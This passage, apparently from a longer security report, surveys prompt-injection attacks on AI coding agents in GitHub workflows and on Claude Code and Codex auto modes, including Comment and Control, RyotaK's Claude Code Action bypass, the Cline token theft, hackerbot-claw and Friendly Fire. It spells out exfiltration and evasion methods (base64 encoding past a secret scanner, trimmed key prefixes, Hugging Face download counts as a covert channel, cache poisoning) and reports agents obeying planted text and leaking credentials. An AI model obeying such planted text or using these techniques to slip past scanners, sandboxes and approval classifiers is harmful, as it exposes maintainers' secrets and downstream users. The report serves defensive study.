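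4. Claude runs a command that lists the programs on the runner and their environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. Workflows often use them to pass credentials to programs.
5. Claude includes the output in its report, and the software posts the report as a comment on the pull request.

The comment included the project's Anthropic API key and a GitHub access token as a "security finding". The same output went into the workflow's log, which few people check. GitHub's automatic token expires when the job ends, so a thief has little time to use it, but a thief can use an API key to run Anthropic's models at the project's expense until somebody revokes it.

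Step 4 was possible because Anthropic's software started Claude without limiting its tools and passed on every environment variable it had received. The attacker starts the agent in this attack, whereas in the Agentjacking attack on Sentry users, the attacker had to wait for a developer to ask an agent about errors.

### The same attack on Gemini and Copilot

Gemini CLI Action works on GitHub issues, which are bug reports and requests that anyone with an account can usually open on a public project. The workflow put the issue's title, text and comments into Gemini's prompt. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes how the researchers opened an issue and added comments with a fake section of instructions. Gemini then posted its own API key in a public comment.

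Copilot was harder to attack because GitHub had added three protections that don't depend on the model's judgement. Guan got past all of them:

- A filter removed credentials from the environment of any command Copilot ran. But the program that started those commands still had the credentials, as did a second program that connected Copilot to its tools, and a command could read the environment of both.
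- A scanner looked for credentials in Copilot's code before it left the runner. The planted instructions had Copilot encode the output in base64, which represents data with a different set of characters, so the scanner didn't recognise the tokens.
- A firewall blocked connections to unapproved addresses. It had to allow GitHub, because Copilot submits its work there, so the credentials left in a file attached to an ordinary pull request.

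The file held four credentials. The attacker couldn't start Copilot directly, since someone on the project had to assign the issue to it. But the instructions were in an HTML comment, which GitHub hides when it displays an issue, so that person would have seen only a harmless request for help with debugging.

These were demonstrations by researchers, and Guan doesn't say in his account how many attempts each one took. They show that the attack could work against the versions he tested, but not how often.

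### Which workflows give outsiders access to secrets

An outsider normally can't write to a project's repository, so they make their own copy, called a fork, and submit a pull request from there. What the workflow then receives depends mainly on the event that starts it:

| What starts the workflow | Who can cause it on a public project | Does the runner receive the project's secrets? |
|---|---|---|
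| `pull_request`, from a fork | Anyone | Not by default, apart from a read-only GitHub token |
| `pull_request`, from a branch of the same repository | People with write access | Yes, if the workflow uses them |
| `pull_request_target` | Anyone | Yes, if the workflow uses them |
| A new issue or comment | Usually anyone | Yes, if the workflow uses them |

The default in the first row would have stopped Guan's attack on Claude Code Security Review, but it would also have stopped the review itself, because the software needs an API key to call Claude. A project that wants AI reviews of outside contributions must therefore supply at least one secret. Guan notes that some projects do so with `pull_request_target`, but doesn't estimate how many of them run one of the three agents.

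Some agents also check who triggered them. Anthropic's more general Claude Code Action, for example, normally responds only to people with write access, but a project can open it to everyone. OpenAI's Codex action has a similar setting. Cyber Security News' *Researchers Hack Google’s Gemini CLI Through Prompt Injections in GitHub Actions* warned against opening either to all users. The check can also fail. GMO Flatt Security found a way around it that affected Anthropic's own Claude Code repository.

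A frontier lab's private repositories are less exposed because outsiders can't open issues or pull requests there. However, the workflow would process requests from an intruder with an engineer's stolen access token as if they came from the engineer, and the intruder could use the reviewer's credentials to gain further access.

### The vendors' responses

All three companies confirmed the findings and paid Guan, but none of them removed the agent's ability to run commands on a machine with secrets. The table draws on Guan's account and on what he later told SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*:

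| Agent | Bounty | Response | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | $100 | Blocked the command that lists running programs and added security advice to the documentation | Claude could still run other commands |
| Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | Added instructions telling Gemini to resist such attacks | Gemini had the same tools as before |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | $500 | Called the problem a known limitation of the design and said it was looking for ways to restrict access | Commands could still read other programs' environment variables |

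GitHub closed Guan's report, saying it couldn't reproduce the problem and that the risk wasn't significant. It reopened the report after he reconstructed the filter's code and showed that GitHub had designed it to prevent this kind of leak.

Anthropic rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws. But according to Claw Times, which cites The Register, none of the companies published a security advisory or a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws. Many companies use automated scanners that check their software against that catalogue, and without an entry, such a scanner would not warn a project running an old version.

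### Does Anthropic's warning answer the criticism?

Anthropic told Guan that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", and its documentation says to use the action only on trusted pull requests. That limit is reasonable for a company where only employees can propose changes. A public project can also require a maintainer to approve each outsider's workflow before it runs. A maintainer who read the title of Guan's pull request would probably have noticed something wrong.

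But the warning is about who submits a change, and a trusted person can submit text that somebody else wrote. A developer may copy code from a public project or update a software package whose comments contain planted instructions. The developer may not have read all of it, which is one reason to have a reviewer. Public projects that accept code from strangers also have the most to gain from a security review, but to follow the warning they would have to go without this one.

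The warning is a fair answer to anyone who expected the product to resist prompt injection, but it doesn't justify letting the reviewer run almost any command. Guan's main criticism is that Anthropic ignored least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the permissions it needs. Claude has to read code to review it, but it doesn't need to list every program on the runner. Anthropic could have allowed only the tools needed for a review, which would have protected users who never read the documentation.

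Anthropic's fix instead blocked the single command Guan had used. He pointed out that system files contain the same information, though he told SecurityWeek that he hadn't tried to fully bypass the fix. Two weeks after he published, Microsoft reported that Claude Code Action exposed those files.

### A file-reading tool outside the sandbox

Claude Code Action can review code, answer questions and make changes. Anthropic had protected it better than it had protected the security reviewer. When a project let outsiders trigger the action, Claude's commands ran in a sandbox, without the runner's credentials in their environment.

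Microsoft found that this protection didn't cover the Read tool, which Claude uses to open files. The Read tool ran inside the main program, outside the sandbox. Linux exposes a program's environment variables as a file, so Claude could read the Anthropic API key from that file without running a command.

In a laboratory test with the sandbox switched on, Microsoft planted a message that described the task as a compliance review and asked for the key without its first seven characters. Those characters are the same for every key of this kind, so an attacker can add them back. Without them, the key was harder to recognise for the model, which might otherwise have refused to print it, and for GitHub's secret scanner. Depending on the workflow's settings, the attacker could receive the key through a web request, a comment or the public log. On a public project, the attacker can read those settings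 in advance.

Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026. Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in Claude Code 2.1.128 by stopping the Read tool from opening sensitive system files.

Finding the flaw took some expertise. Microsoft first gave a frontier model access to a runner and had it look for weaknesses on its own, but it found nothing useful in an hour. The researchers then gave the model the action's code, directed its search, and tested variations themselves.

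Microsoft had started the research after seeing attackers plant prompt injections in public repositories that used several companies' agents. One attacker opened an issue, disguised as a request to add diagnostic telemetry, on a fork of a large documentation project. The issue gave an AI agent step-by-step instructions to find a page, add an invisible image with malicious code, and submit the change as a pull request. The agent added the code. If someone had merged the change and published the page, the code would have stolen visitors' session tokens, which keep them logged in.

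Microsoft thinks the attacker was using the fork to test messages before trying them elsewhere. This is good evidence that people outside research teams are working on such attacks, but Microsoft doesn't report that the attacker stole anything.

### Attacks on the labs' own repositories

At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI (Google's command-line coding agent) and Codex. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Meged found the flaws in repositories belonging to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, where the agents ran in their default configurations. The work is therefore better evidence about frontier labs than a demonstration in a researcher's own repository.

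Accounts differ on how much the researcher obtained. Witts (2026) writes in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that the researcher stole secrets from the vendors' own repositories. *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (Help Net Security, 2026) names only Anthropic's system as having leaked secrets.

#### Claude Code

In Meged's first attack on Claude Code, text in a GitHub issue led to remote code execution on the runner and exposed GitHub and Anthropic credentials. Anthropic fixed the flaw, and he found another way in. This happened several times, and Anthropic paid him each time. Meged told Help Net Security that the fixes weren't careless, but that each one showed him "exactly where to look next". He thinks paying for each bypass separately can make a design problem look like a series of isolated bugs.

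By the last round he was getting data out through Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish AI models. Claude Code's web-fetching tool had the entire site pre-approved, so Claude could request any file there without asking for permission. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files as downloads. An attacker could publish several models, assign a meaning to each, and work out the stolen data from which download counts went up, without Claude ever contacting a server the attacker controlled.

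MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026) lists this flaw as CVE-2026-54316, fixed in version 2.1.163. GitLab notes that users with automatic updates received the fix. Intruder shows two severity scores, 9.1 on an older version of CVSS and 6.0 on the current one. The higher score assumes that an attacker could alter data as well as extract it, and that the attack needs no user involvement. The published description covers only extracting data, so the lower score seems more accurate.

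#### Gemini CLI

Google's advisory for Gemini CLI, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), covers more than one problem and has the maximum severity score of 10.0. Meged had used the security settings Google recommends for workflows that handle untrusted input, but Gemini CLI didn't enforce one of the restrictions when it ran a command. A command could then read credentials from the environment of the program that had started it, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*. Copilot's filter had also failed to prevent this.

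A related problem, CVE-2026-12537, involved a settings file in the project's folder. MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) explains that a malicious version of this file could run an attacker's commands on the runner before the sandbox started. MITRE credits Meged and another researcher, Devansh Batham. Google fixed the problem in Gemini CLI 0.39.1 and version 0.1.22 of its GitHub action. Google also changed how Gemini CLI decides what to trust when nobody is present to approve its actions, even though this could break existing workflows.

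#### Codex

OpenAI's workflow for finding duplicate issues ran Codex agents one after another in the same folder. Codex reads standing instructions from a file called AGENTS.md. Its sandbox protected certain files from changes, but an attacker could get the first agent to write a malicious AGENTS.md, which the second agent would follow. The second agent might never see the original issue, so checking it for planted text just before the second stage wouldn't help. OpenAI separated the stages in its workflow and now describes AGENTS.md as untrusted input. Underhill reports that other organisations with similar workflows may still be vulnerable.

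SC Media reports that Novee found similar configurations of the three agents in more than 100 public repositories. Whether an attack on one of these repositories would succeed also depends on the software version and the available credentials. When MITRE published its two records in June 2026, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, listed no known exploitation of either flaw.

### What a more resistant model would have prevented

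Meged describes prompt injection as "just the delivery mechanism" and blames the software around the models, often called the harness. The harness controls which tools a model can use, what those tools can access and where the output goes. He argues that two decisions can each look safe but together cause a leak, for example when one part of the harness approves a command and another publishes its output.

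He is right about the harness, but the models also failed. Guan's pull request title would have had no effect if Claude had treated it only as a title. The attacks through Claude Code's Read tool and Hugging Face also required a model to follow planted text first. A more resistant model would have made these attacks less reliable.

According to MITRE, the attack through the Gemini settings file runs the attacker's commands while the software is starting the sandbox, so even a model that never obeyed planted text would not have prevented it. The cause was an ordinary software flaw, like the ones Ormandy found in Symantec's antivirus engine, and Google could fix it in the code.

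Developers can also fix the software flaws that contributed to the other attacks. If the Read tool had run in the same sandbox as Claude's commands, it could not have found the API key in its environment, whatever instructions the planted text contained. This protection is much stronger than the instructions Google added to Gemini in response to Guan, which work only when the model follows them.

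Software fixes can still be too narrow. Blocking one command left other ways to read the same credentials, and blocking certain files left other ways to send data out. Microsoft therefore recommends the Agents Rule of Two, under which a workflow should never combine untrusted input, access to secrets, and the ability to change things or send data out.

GitHub announced plans in March 2026 to limit which parts of a workflow receive each secret and to add a firewall for outgoing connections, according to Techzine. The first change could keep credentials away from an agent that doesn't need them. The firewall would do less against Comment and Control, because all three agents leaked the credentials through GitHub itself, which the workflow must be able to reach.

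## The flaw that exposed Anthropic's own Claude Code repository

In January 2026 RyotaK, a researcher at the Japanese security company GMO Flatt Security, found a way to start Anthropic's Claude Code Action without the repository write access it normally requires. Anthropic ran the action on its own public repositories, including the one that holds the action's source code. An attacker who opened an issue there could therefore have changed software that other companies run in their CI/CD workflows.

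### From an issue to write access

The workflow used Claude to triage, or sort, new issues, for example by adding labels. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) explains how an outsider could get past the permission check. The check required the account that triggered the workflow to have write access to the repository. It made an exception for GitHub Apps, which are programs that act on GitHub under their own names, and accepted any account name ending in "[bot]".

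Anyone can create an app, and an app can open an issue on any public repository, even one where nobody has installed it. The exception therefore also covered apps that the project's administrators had not chosen to install. An attacker could install a new app on their own repository and use it to open an issue on Anthropic's. When people call Claude by mentioning it in a comment, a second check confirms that the account belongs to a human. The triage workflow used a different mode, which runs a fixed prompt automatically and had no such check.

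Claude then fetched the text of the issue. RyotaK had written it to look like an error message from the tool that fetches issues, with advice to try again using certain commands. Claude treated the error as real and ran the commands. RyotaK notes that the short version he published doesn't work reliably and that the real exploit needed more careful wording, but he gives no success rate.

The commands read the environment variables on the runner. Claude Code let Claude run some simple file-reading commands without approval. The workflow also gave Claude a tool for updating issues, which it used to write the variables into the public issue.

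A workflow can use two of those variables to request an OIDC (OpenID Connect) token from GitHub, which is a signed statement identifying the workflow and the repository it is running in. Claude Code Action sends the OIDC token to Anthropic's server and receives an access token that allows changes to the repository's code, issues and workflow files. Anyone with the two variables could get a genuine OIDC token from GitHub and make the same exchange.

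The attacker could then add malicious code to the action itself, which thousands of other projects use, according to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*. Many workflows name the action by a version label, such as "v1", and download whatever code the label currently points to, so an attacker who moved the label would have reached them. A project that named an exact commit would have kept the old code, so RyotaK's claim that every project using the action would have been compromised is slightly too strong.

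### One model failure among several access-control errors

Only one link in this chain depended on how a language model behaves:

| Link | What went wrong | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider's app started the workflow | The permission check accepted every app | Access control |
| Claude ran commands from the issue | Claude mistook an outsider's text for an error message | Language model |
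| The commands read credentials | The agent could reach credentials that triage doesn't require | Access control |
| Claude published the credentials | Its issue-updating tool could write any text to a public page | Access control |
| The attacker obtained write access to the code | A workflow for sorting issues could get permission to change code | Access control |

Anthropic's engineers could break the chain with ordinary code at every link except the second.

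RyotaK reported the permission flaw on 12 January 2026. Anthropic fixed it four days later by stopping apps from starting the workflow by default. Further fixes followed until April, and version 1.0.94 of the action contains all of them. Anthropic rated the problems 7.8 out of 10 on the current version of CVSS (The Hacker News, 2026) and paid RyotaK $4,800 in total.

He tested the attack only in his own repositories. Attackers exploited variants of a related configuration error before he published, but he doesn't report that anyone used either problem against Anthropic.

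### A setting that admitted everyone

Exploiting the configuration error, which RyotaK reported on 17 January, didn't require an app. The error involved `allowed_non_write_users`, the setting that opens Claude Code Action to everyone. Anthropic's documentation described this as a significant risk and said the setting was suitable only for workflows with very limited permissions, such as issue labelling. Anthropic used it in its own triage workflow and in an example workflow it published for customers, and many projects copied the example.

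In RyotaK's attack, permission to edit issues was enough to reach a workflow that could obtain write access to the code. First, in a different workflow, a planted message got Claude to include its GitHub token in a summary of its work, which the action published by default. The token allowed the attacker to edit other people's issues. The attacker then waited for a trusted person to open an issue that mentioned Claude, and changed the text before Claude read it. The permission check passed because the trusted person had opened the issue, and Claude received the attacker's instructions in the workflow that could obtain write access.

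Anthropic responded by hiding the summaries, ignoring text edited after the workflow started, and removing credentials from the environment of any program Claude launched. The last measure didn't cover Claude's own file-reading tool, which Microsoft (2026) later used to reach the API key. Anthropic also had to restrict GitHub's command-line tool. Its command for viewing an issue accepts a web address as well as an issue number, so an attacker could have had Claude leak a secret by including it in the address of a server the attacker controlled.

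RyotaK says he has reported about 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system and run commands. He advises projects not to use the setting at all.

Sood's *Claude Code Action Bug* explains that the rule about later edits had its own weakness. Researchers at CodeAnt AI, which sells an AI code reviewer, found it in version 1.0.185 and reported it on 5 August 2026. A maintainer can start Claude by adding a label to an issue, and Claude should then see only comments written before that moment. The action identified that moment by searching the issue's history for the most recent use of the label, but it didn't check who had applied it.

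Suppose a maintainer adds the label at 10:01. A collaborator with GitHub's triage role, who can manage issues but can't change code, then writes a comment, removes the label and reapplies it at 10:03. If the action hasn't yet searched the history, it uses 10:03 as the starting time and includes the new comment.

In the researchers' test, the maintainer had asked Claude to copy an approval value from the discussion into a file. The collaborator's comment contained no instructions, only a false value, which the action committed and pushed to the repository. The test used a local stand-in for the model, so it can't show how Claude would respond. But resistance to prompt injection wouldn't help much here, because copying the value was the assigned task.

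Anthropic rated this flaw's severity at 7.5 and had not confirmed a fixed version by 24 August. An outsider would first need to obtain the triage role to exploit it, which makes it much less dangerous than the flaw RyotaK found.

### The theft of Cline's publishing token

Cline, an open-source coding tool with about five million installs, was compromised. In December 2025, its developers set up Claude Code Action to triage new issues, let any GitHub user trigger the workflow, and allowed Claude to run any command. In *Clinejection*, security researcher Adnan Khan explained how someone could use this setup to take control of Cline's releases.

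The attacker first opens an issue and uses its title to tell Claude to install a supposed helper tool. Installing it runs the attacker's script before Claude can inspect the commands. Khan tested this part in a copy of the repository, and Claude Opus 4.5 complied every time.

Cline had restricted the workflow's GitHub permissions, and the only secret it directly exposed was an Anthropic API key. But an attacker could reach the release credentials through the cache, where workflows keep files to save time. All workflows on the repository's main branch shared it. An attacker on the triage runner couldn't overwrite existing files in the cache, but could add more than 10 gigabytes of junk to make GitHub delete the older files, then put malicious ones in their place. The workflow that published Cline's nightly test version would load those files at about 2 a.m. and run the attacker's code with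 access to the publishing tokens. Those tokens could also publish the ordinary version.

Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company, which acted only after he published on 9 February. Someone had probably exploited the flaw by then, since nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February had failed in a way consistent with a poisoned cache. The day after publication, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working Cline credentials, and he passed the warning on.

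Cline replied that it had replaced them all, but its staff had deleted the wrong npm token. They had checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one. On 17 February someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program.

According to the company's account in *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the program was identical to the previous version, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent that users hadn't asked for. The release stayed up for about eight hours, and StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Cline found no unauthorised changes to its source code or its editor extensions, and no theft of user data.

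It is certain that the token was stolen and the release was unauthorised, but only very likely that prompt injection played a part. Khan considered the triage workflow the most obvious way in, and Cline's explanation describes the same route, but neither identifies the issue that started the attack. The harm was small because whoever held the token chose to add something harmless. The same access would have let them install a program that stole credentials from thousands of developers.

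Cline removed its AI triage and stopped using the cache in release workflows. It also replaced its long-lived npm token with short-lived credentials that GitHub helps issue when a release workflow runs. A thief can't save these credentials for later, as Cline's attacker did with the old token, but RyotaK's attack shows that malicious commands on a runner may be able to request new ones.

### HackerBot-Claw and an attack that Claude refused

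Four days after the unauthorised Cline release, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking workflows in public repositories. It described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. In *hackerbot-claw*, Sharma (2026) counts at least seven targets, including projects from Microsoft, Datadog and Aqua Security.

Sources differ on how many of the seven repositories the account ran code in. Sharma's article says at least four in one place and at least six in another. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) says five. Datadog Security Labs' *The Case For Github Actions Security After Recent Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) says more than half, which is consistent with all of these figures.

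Most of these attacks did not involve a language model on the victim's side. Some workflows ran scripts from an outsider's pull request with access to the project's credentials. Others inserted branch or file names into commands without treating them as plain text, so a command contained in a name would run. At awesome-go, a popular list of software written in Go, four attempts failed before the fifth and sixth ran the attacker's code. The sixth sent out a GitHub token with write access to the repository.

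The worst damage was to Trivy, Aqua Security's widely used scanner for software flaws. The attacker stole an access token through a workflow and used it to change the repository within 19 minutes. Aqua Security later found that the attacker had used the token to make the repository private, replace it with an empty one, and delete the releases from version 0.27.0 to 0.69.1. The attacker also published a suspicious file to an extension marketplace under Trivy's name. Datadog treats TeamPCP's publication of malicious Trivy versions as a separate attack.

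One target, the ambient-code/platform project, did use an AI code reviewer. It had opened Claude Code Action to everyone and let it load files from outsiders' pull requests. The attacker replaced CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that Claude reads before starting work, with a request to alter the project's front page and post a false approval. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused and warned the maintainers, and did the same when the attacker tried again with instructions disguised as review guidelines.

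The project had also limited Claude to a few commands for reading and commenting on pull requests, so Claude couldn't have changed the front page even if it had obeyed, although it could have posted the false approval. Two refusals are weak evidence that Claude would resist more careful attacks, and the same model followed Tenet's planted firewall log nine times out of ten.

### Google's and OpenAI's repositories

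Google had made similar mistakes. According to Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, the security company Aikido found that Google's Gemini CLI repository used a Gemini agent to triage issues and gave it access to a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token. Google had allowed the agent only a few commands, but one of them could edit issues, which was enough to publish a secret. Aikido demonstrated the leak in a private copy with test credentials. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report.

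In April 2026 another company, Pillar Security, found a new way into the same repository. Lisichkin (2026), in *My Agentic Trust Issues*, reports that Google was by then withholding the GitHub token from Gemini's environment, but an earlier step in the workflow had saved a copy in a file that Gemini could read. The token couldn't change code, but it could start other workflows. One of those had permission to change code and would run whatever version of the project the caller specified, including the attacker's.

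Gemini CLI was also running in a mode that approved every command automatically. At the time, this mode made it ignore the workflow's list of permitted commands. Google disabled the triage workflow on several repositories the day after Pillar's first report. A week later, it released a version of Gemini CLI that enforced the list, and covered the fix in the same advisory as Meged's finding.

Pillar showed the full attack only in its own copy, where it relaxed Gemini's instructions to make the first step easier. Its test on Draco, a smaller Google project, is stronger evidence that an outsider could have taken that step. The researchers opened an issue on Draco's live repository, and Gemini posted a working API key and OIDC credentials in that issue. The researchers immediately erased the text and told Google. At least eight other Google repositories used the same workflow. Lisichkin writes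 that Gemini had refused people who asked for secrets by name, but ran Pillar's command because the request never mentioned secrets.

There is less evidence about OpenAI. Its Codex action has two relevant protections by default, and Daelman found that a project would be vulnerable only if it weakened both. In OpenAI's own repository, Meged could only hijack the next Codex agent's run. Security Arsenal (2026) distinguishes this from his results against Anthropic and Google, where he ran code on the companies' runners.

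### What write access would have given an attacker

Most of the agents in these cases sorted issues, and a lab could stop using AI for that without losing any security. But Claude Code Action also reviews code, using the same permission check and often the same credentials, so RyotaK's findings also apply to automatic security reviews of outsiders' contributions.

Anyone can read the code in a public repository, so an attacker who steals a write token gains the ability to change it. The token doesn't let the attacker into the servers that hold a lab's model weights. To get closer to the weights, the attacker would have to get malicious code into a place with more access, such as an engineer's laptop or a private repository.

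A poisoned action could have provided such a route. RyotaK expected the change to spread to Anthropic's own repositories as well as its customers'. If a private repository had used the poisoned version, the attacker's code would have had access to any source code and credentials the workflow could reach. Any further access would have depended on how well Anthropic separates those workflows from the systems that store its models. RyotaK didn't test that separation.

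## The Friendly Fire attack on AI review of third-party code

Most software depends on libraries, packages of code that its developers did not write and have often not read. Anthropic and OpenAI promote their coding agents as a way to check such code for security problems. On 8 July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, an American AI policy research group, published Friendly Fire, an attack that exploits this use. When a user asks Claude Code or Codex to test the security of a malicious library, the agent runs the attacker's program on the user's machine.

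RyotaK's and Meged's attacks began with text submitted to the target's repository. Friendly Fire arrives inside a library that the target chose to examine, so keeping a repository private does not protect against it.

### From a README file to a running program

Milanov and Khlaaf copied geopy, a popular Python library for looking up map coordinates. They added a script, a disguised program and a decoy file, and edited the README, the text file that introduces a project to its users. They then asked the agent to perform security testing on the folder:

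1. The agent reads the README, which recommends a script called `security.sh` as a way to find security issues before submitting a change.
2. The agent opens the script, which mentions three well-known tools for checking code and also starts a program called `code_policies`.
3. The agent tries to judge whether the program is safe. The program is compiled, which makes it hard to read, but the decoy file has a matching name and contains the source code of a harmless code checker. The researchers had put pieces of text from the decoy into the program so that the two seemed to belong together.
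4. The agent runs the script, which starts the attacker's program. In some runs, the agent started the program directly.

Earlier attacks on coding agents hid commands in a project's configuration files, and Anthropic released three patches against these in six months. Friendly Fire uses a README, which is only text, so it works without the user accepting Claude Code's warning about trusting a folder. When the maintainer of another project, jqwik, planted an instruction telling agents to delete its code, Claude Code detected it and stopped. The geopy README is milder. It doesn't tell agents to delete anything, and running a project's own security script is a normal part of testing it.

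### Why the approval systems let the command through

The attack works in Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's auto-review mode, which let AI approve commands in the user's place. In July, users had to switch these modes on. Milanov and Khlaaf otherwise left both agents as installed.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two checks. One scans the files and web pages Claude reads and adds a warning if something looks like an attempt to hijack Claude. The other is a language-model classifier that decides whether each potentially risky action may go ahead. The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions but not the files Claude has read, so text planted in those files can't influence it directly.

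This protects the classifier from a malicious README but also hides where a command came from. In the geopy test, the classifier's input would have included the user's request for security testing and Claude's proposal to run a script called `security.sh`. AI Now doesn't report why the classifier approved this. Anthropic's default rules tell it to block code cloned from outside repositories, but the researchers had already put the library on the machine and didn't mention in their request that the library came from an outside source.

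When Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far, the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. It could easily misread a request for security testing in the same way.

Codex relies first on a sandbox. By default, commands run without network access and can change files only in permitted folders (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). Auto-review is a second agent that decides whether a command may go beyond the sandbox's limits. According to OpenAI's documentation, it doesn't check routine commands that stay within those limits.

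The geopy program may therefore have run inside the Codex sandbox without any review, or auto-review may have allowed it to run outside. AI Now doesn't say which happened, or whether the sandbox was on. Inside the default sandbox, the program couldn't have sent stolen data over the network, so the result would be much less serious than the Claude Code result.

### How strong the evidence is

The researchers developed the attack against Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it then worked unchanged against Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This makes the attack more practical, because an attacker who plants text in a public library can't know which agent will read it.

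In some runs, the newer Claude models noticed discrepancies but ran the program anyway. Sonnet 5 found that the program and the decoy weren't part of the official geopy, and Opus 4.8 found that the program didn't match its supposed source code. Either finding would give a human reviewer good reason to stop. Shah concluded from his log experiment that detecting an attack and resisting it are separate abilities. These runs support his conclusion, although the models did not recognise the program as malicious. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether geopy contained any prompt injections, neither found them.

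Milanov and Khlaaf write that they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but they don't give the number of trials or a success rate for any model. Their result shows that the attack can work on all four models, but the success rate on each could be 20% or 95%. They also don't say how often the newer models noticed the mismatch, so the test can't show whether stronger models are more or less vulnerable.

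Even at a 5% success rate, an attacker who compromised a library that agents were reviewing at 1,000 organisations would get the program running at about 50 of them.

The researchers ended the test once the program ran, and did not try to gain higher privileges, reach other machines or escape a sandbox. Running the program is already serious on a machine without a sandbox, because it can read any credentials the user can. The Hacker News (2026) found no reports of the attack being used outside the laboratory. The researchers published their files with a harmless program in place of the malicious one, so others can check the result.

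### AI Now's argument against defensive agents

Milanov and Khlaaf conclude more broadly that language models can't reliably separate data from instructions, and they don't think a model update can fix this. An agent that reviews outside code has to read strangers' text, and it needs to run commands to do much of the work companies want. Attackers can also revise text that a model rejects, as Tenet did.

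The researchers don't trust the protections around the model either. Sandboxes have flaws, including two disclosed in 2026 in Claude Code's built-in sandbox, and an attacker who can run a program inside a sandbox can use it to look for a way out. Asking a person to approve every command defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent, and people pay less attention as the requests pile up. Staff without security training may not recognise a suspicious command. An agent that can't run commands is much less useful.

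If every protection can fail, an organisation cannot soundly trust the agent with work where a compromise could endanger lives or national security. The researchers therefore advise against letting any agent read untrusted data if it can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems, or if people use its output to make security decisions. The AI Now Institute concludes that such agents are unfit for safety-critical and national security work, and wants governments to reconsider their plans to adopt them. A US executive order of June 2026, by contrast, promotes AI for cyber defence.

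Friendly Fire supports part of this argument by showing that ordinary documentation can lead an agent to run an attacker's program, even when a second AI system checks its commands. The researchers didn't test a sandbox escape, human approval or a read-only agent, so their conclusions about these three cases rest on other evidence.

"Friendly Fire" also rejects the argument that defenders urgently need AI because attackers have it, claiming that nobody has shown that AI helps attackers. That claim looks weak, because Hacktron's researchers used Claude to write the exploit that got them into OpenAI's internal GitHub, and the criminals Sophos discovered used AI agents to develop malware before deploying ransomware.

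### Whether a better model would be enough

In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI, which sells AI security products, agrees that the weakness comes from how language models work. But he blames the danger on agents that combine untrusted data, command execution and access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier to protect them. He thinks companies should separate these capabilities and keep using AI for defence.

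The same attack worked on four models, which suggests the weakness is common but doesn't show that it is permanent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports much better results from a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts worked against Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% worked against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's auto-review.

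Sonnet 5 had failed AI Now's test in slightly older versions of Claude Code. The newer version may be safer, but the attacks were also different. Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic doesn't describe any that involved reviewing a malicious library. Because the test covered only 72 scenarios, attacks could still work in about 4% of similar ones. Attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time even with auto mode's safeguards off, so the test is also weak evidence of how much those safeguards add.

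In August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that he got Opus 5 to run his code in auto mode in 60% to 80% of attempts, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. He started with a request to summarise a web page, then tested three versions of the attack five times each. According to his paraphrase, Anthropic replied that auto mode is a convenience feature with a "best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee".

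Rehberger's result also complicates AI Now's diagnosis. Claude wrote and ran its own code, which loaded a file the attacker had supplied. It never followed a malicious instruction from the website, as Simon Willison (2026) acknowledged in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* after a reader's correction.

In Friendly Fire, even a model that treated the README purely as information could learn from it that the project had a security script, and run the script because the user had asked for security testing. The mistake would be running a stranger's program on a machine where it could do damage. A model that perfectly separated data from instructions might still make this mistake, which strengthens the case for protections outside the model.

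### Human approval

Anthropic's own figures support AI Now's doubts about human approval. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, the organisers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. Many users therefore get the mode that Friendly Fire exploits without switching it on. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

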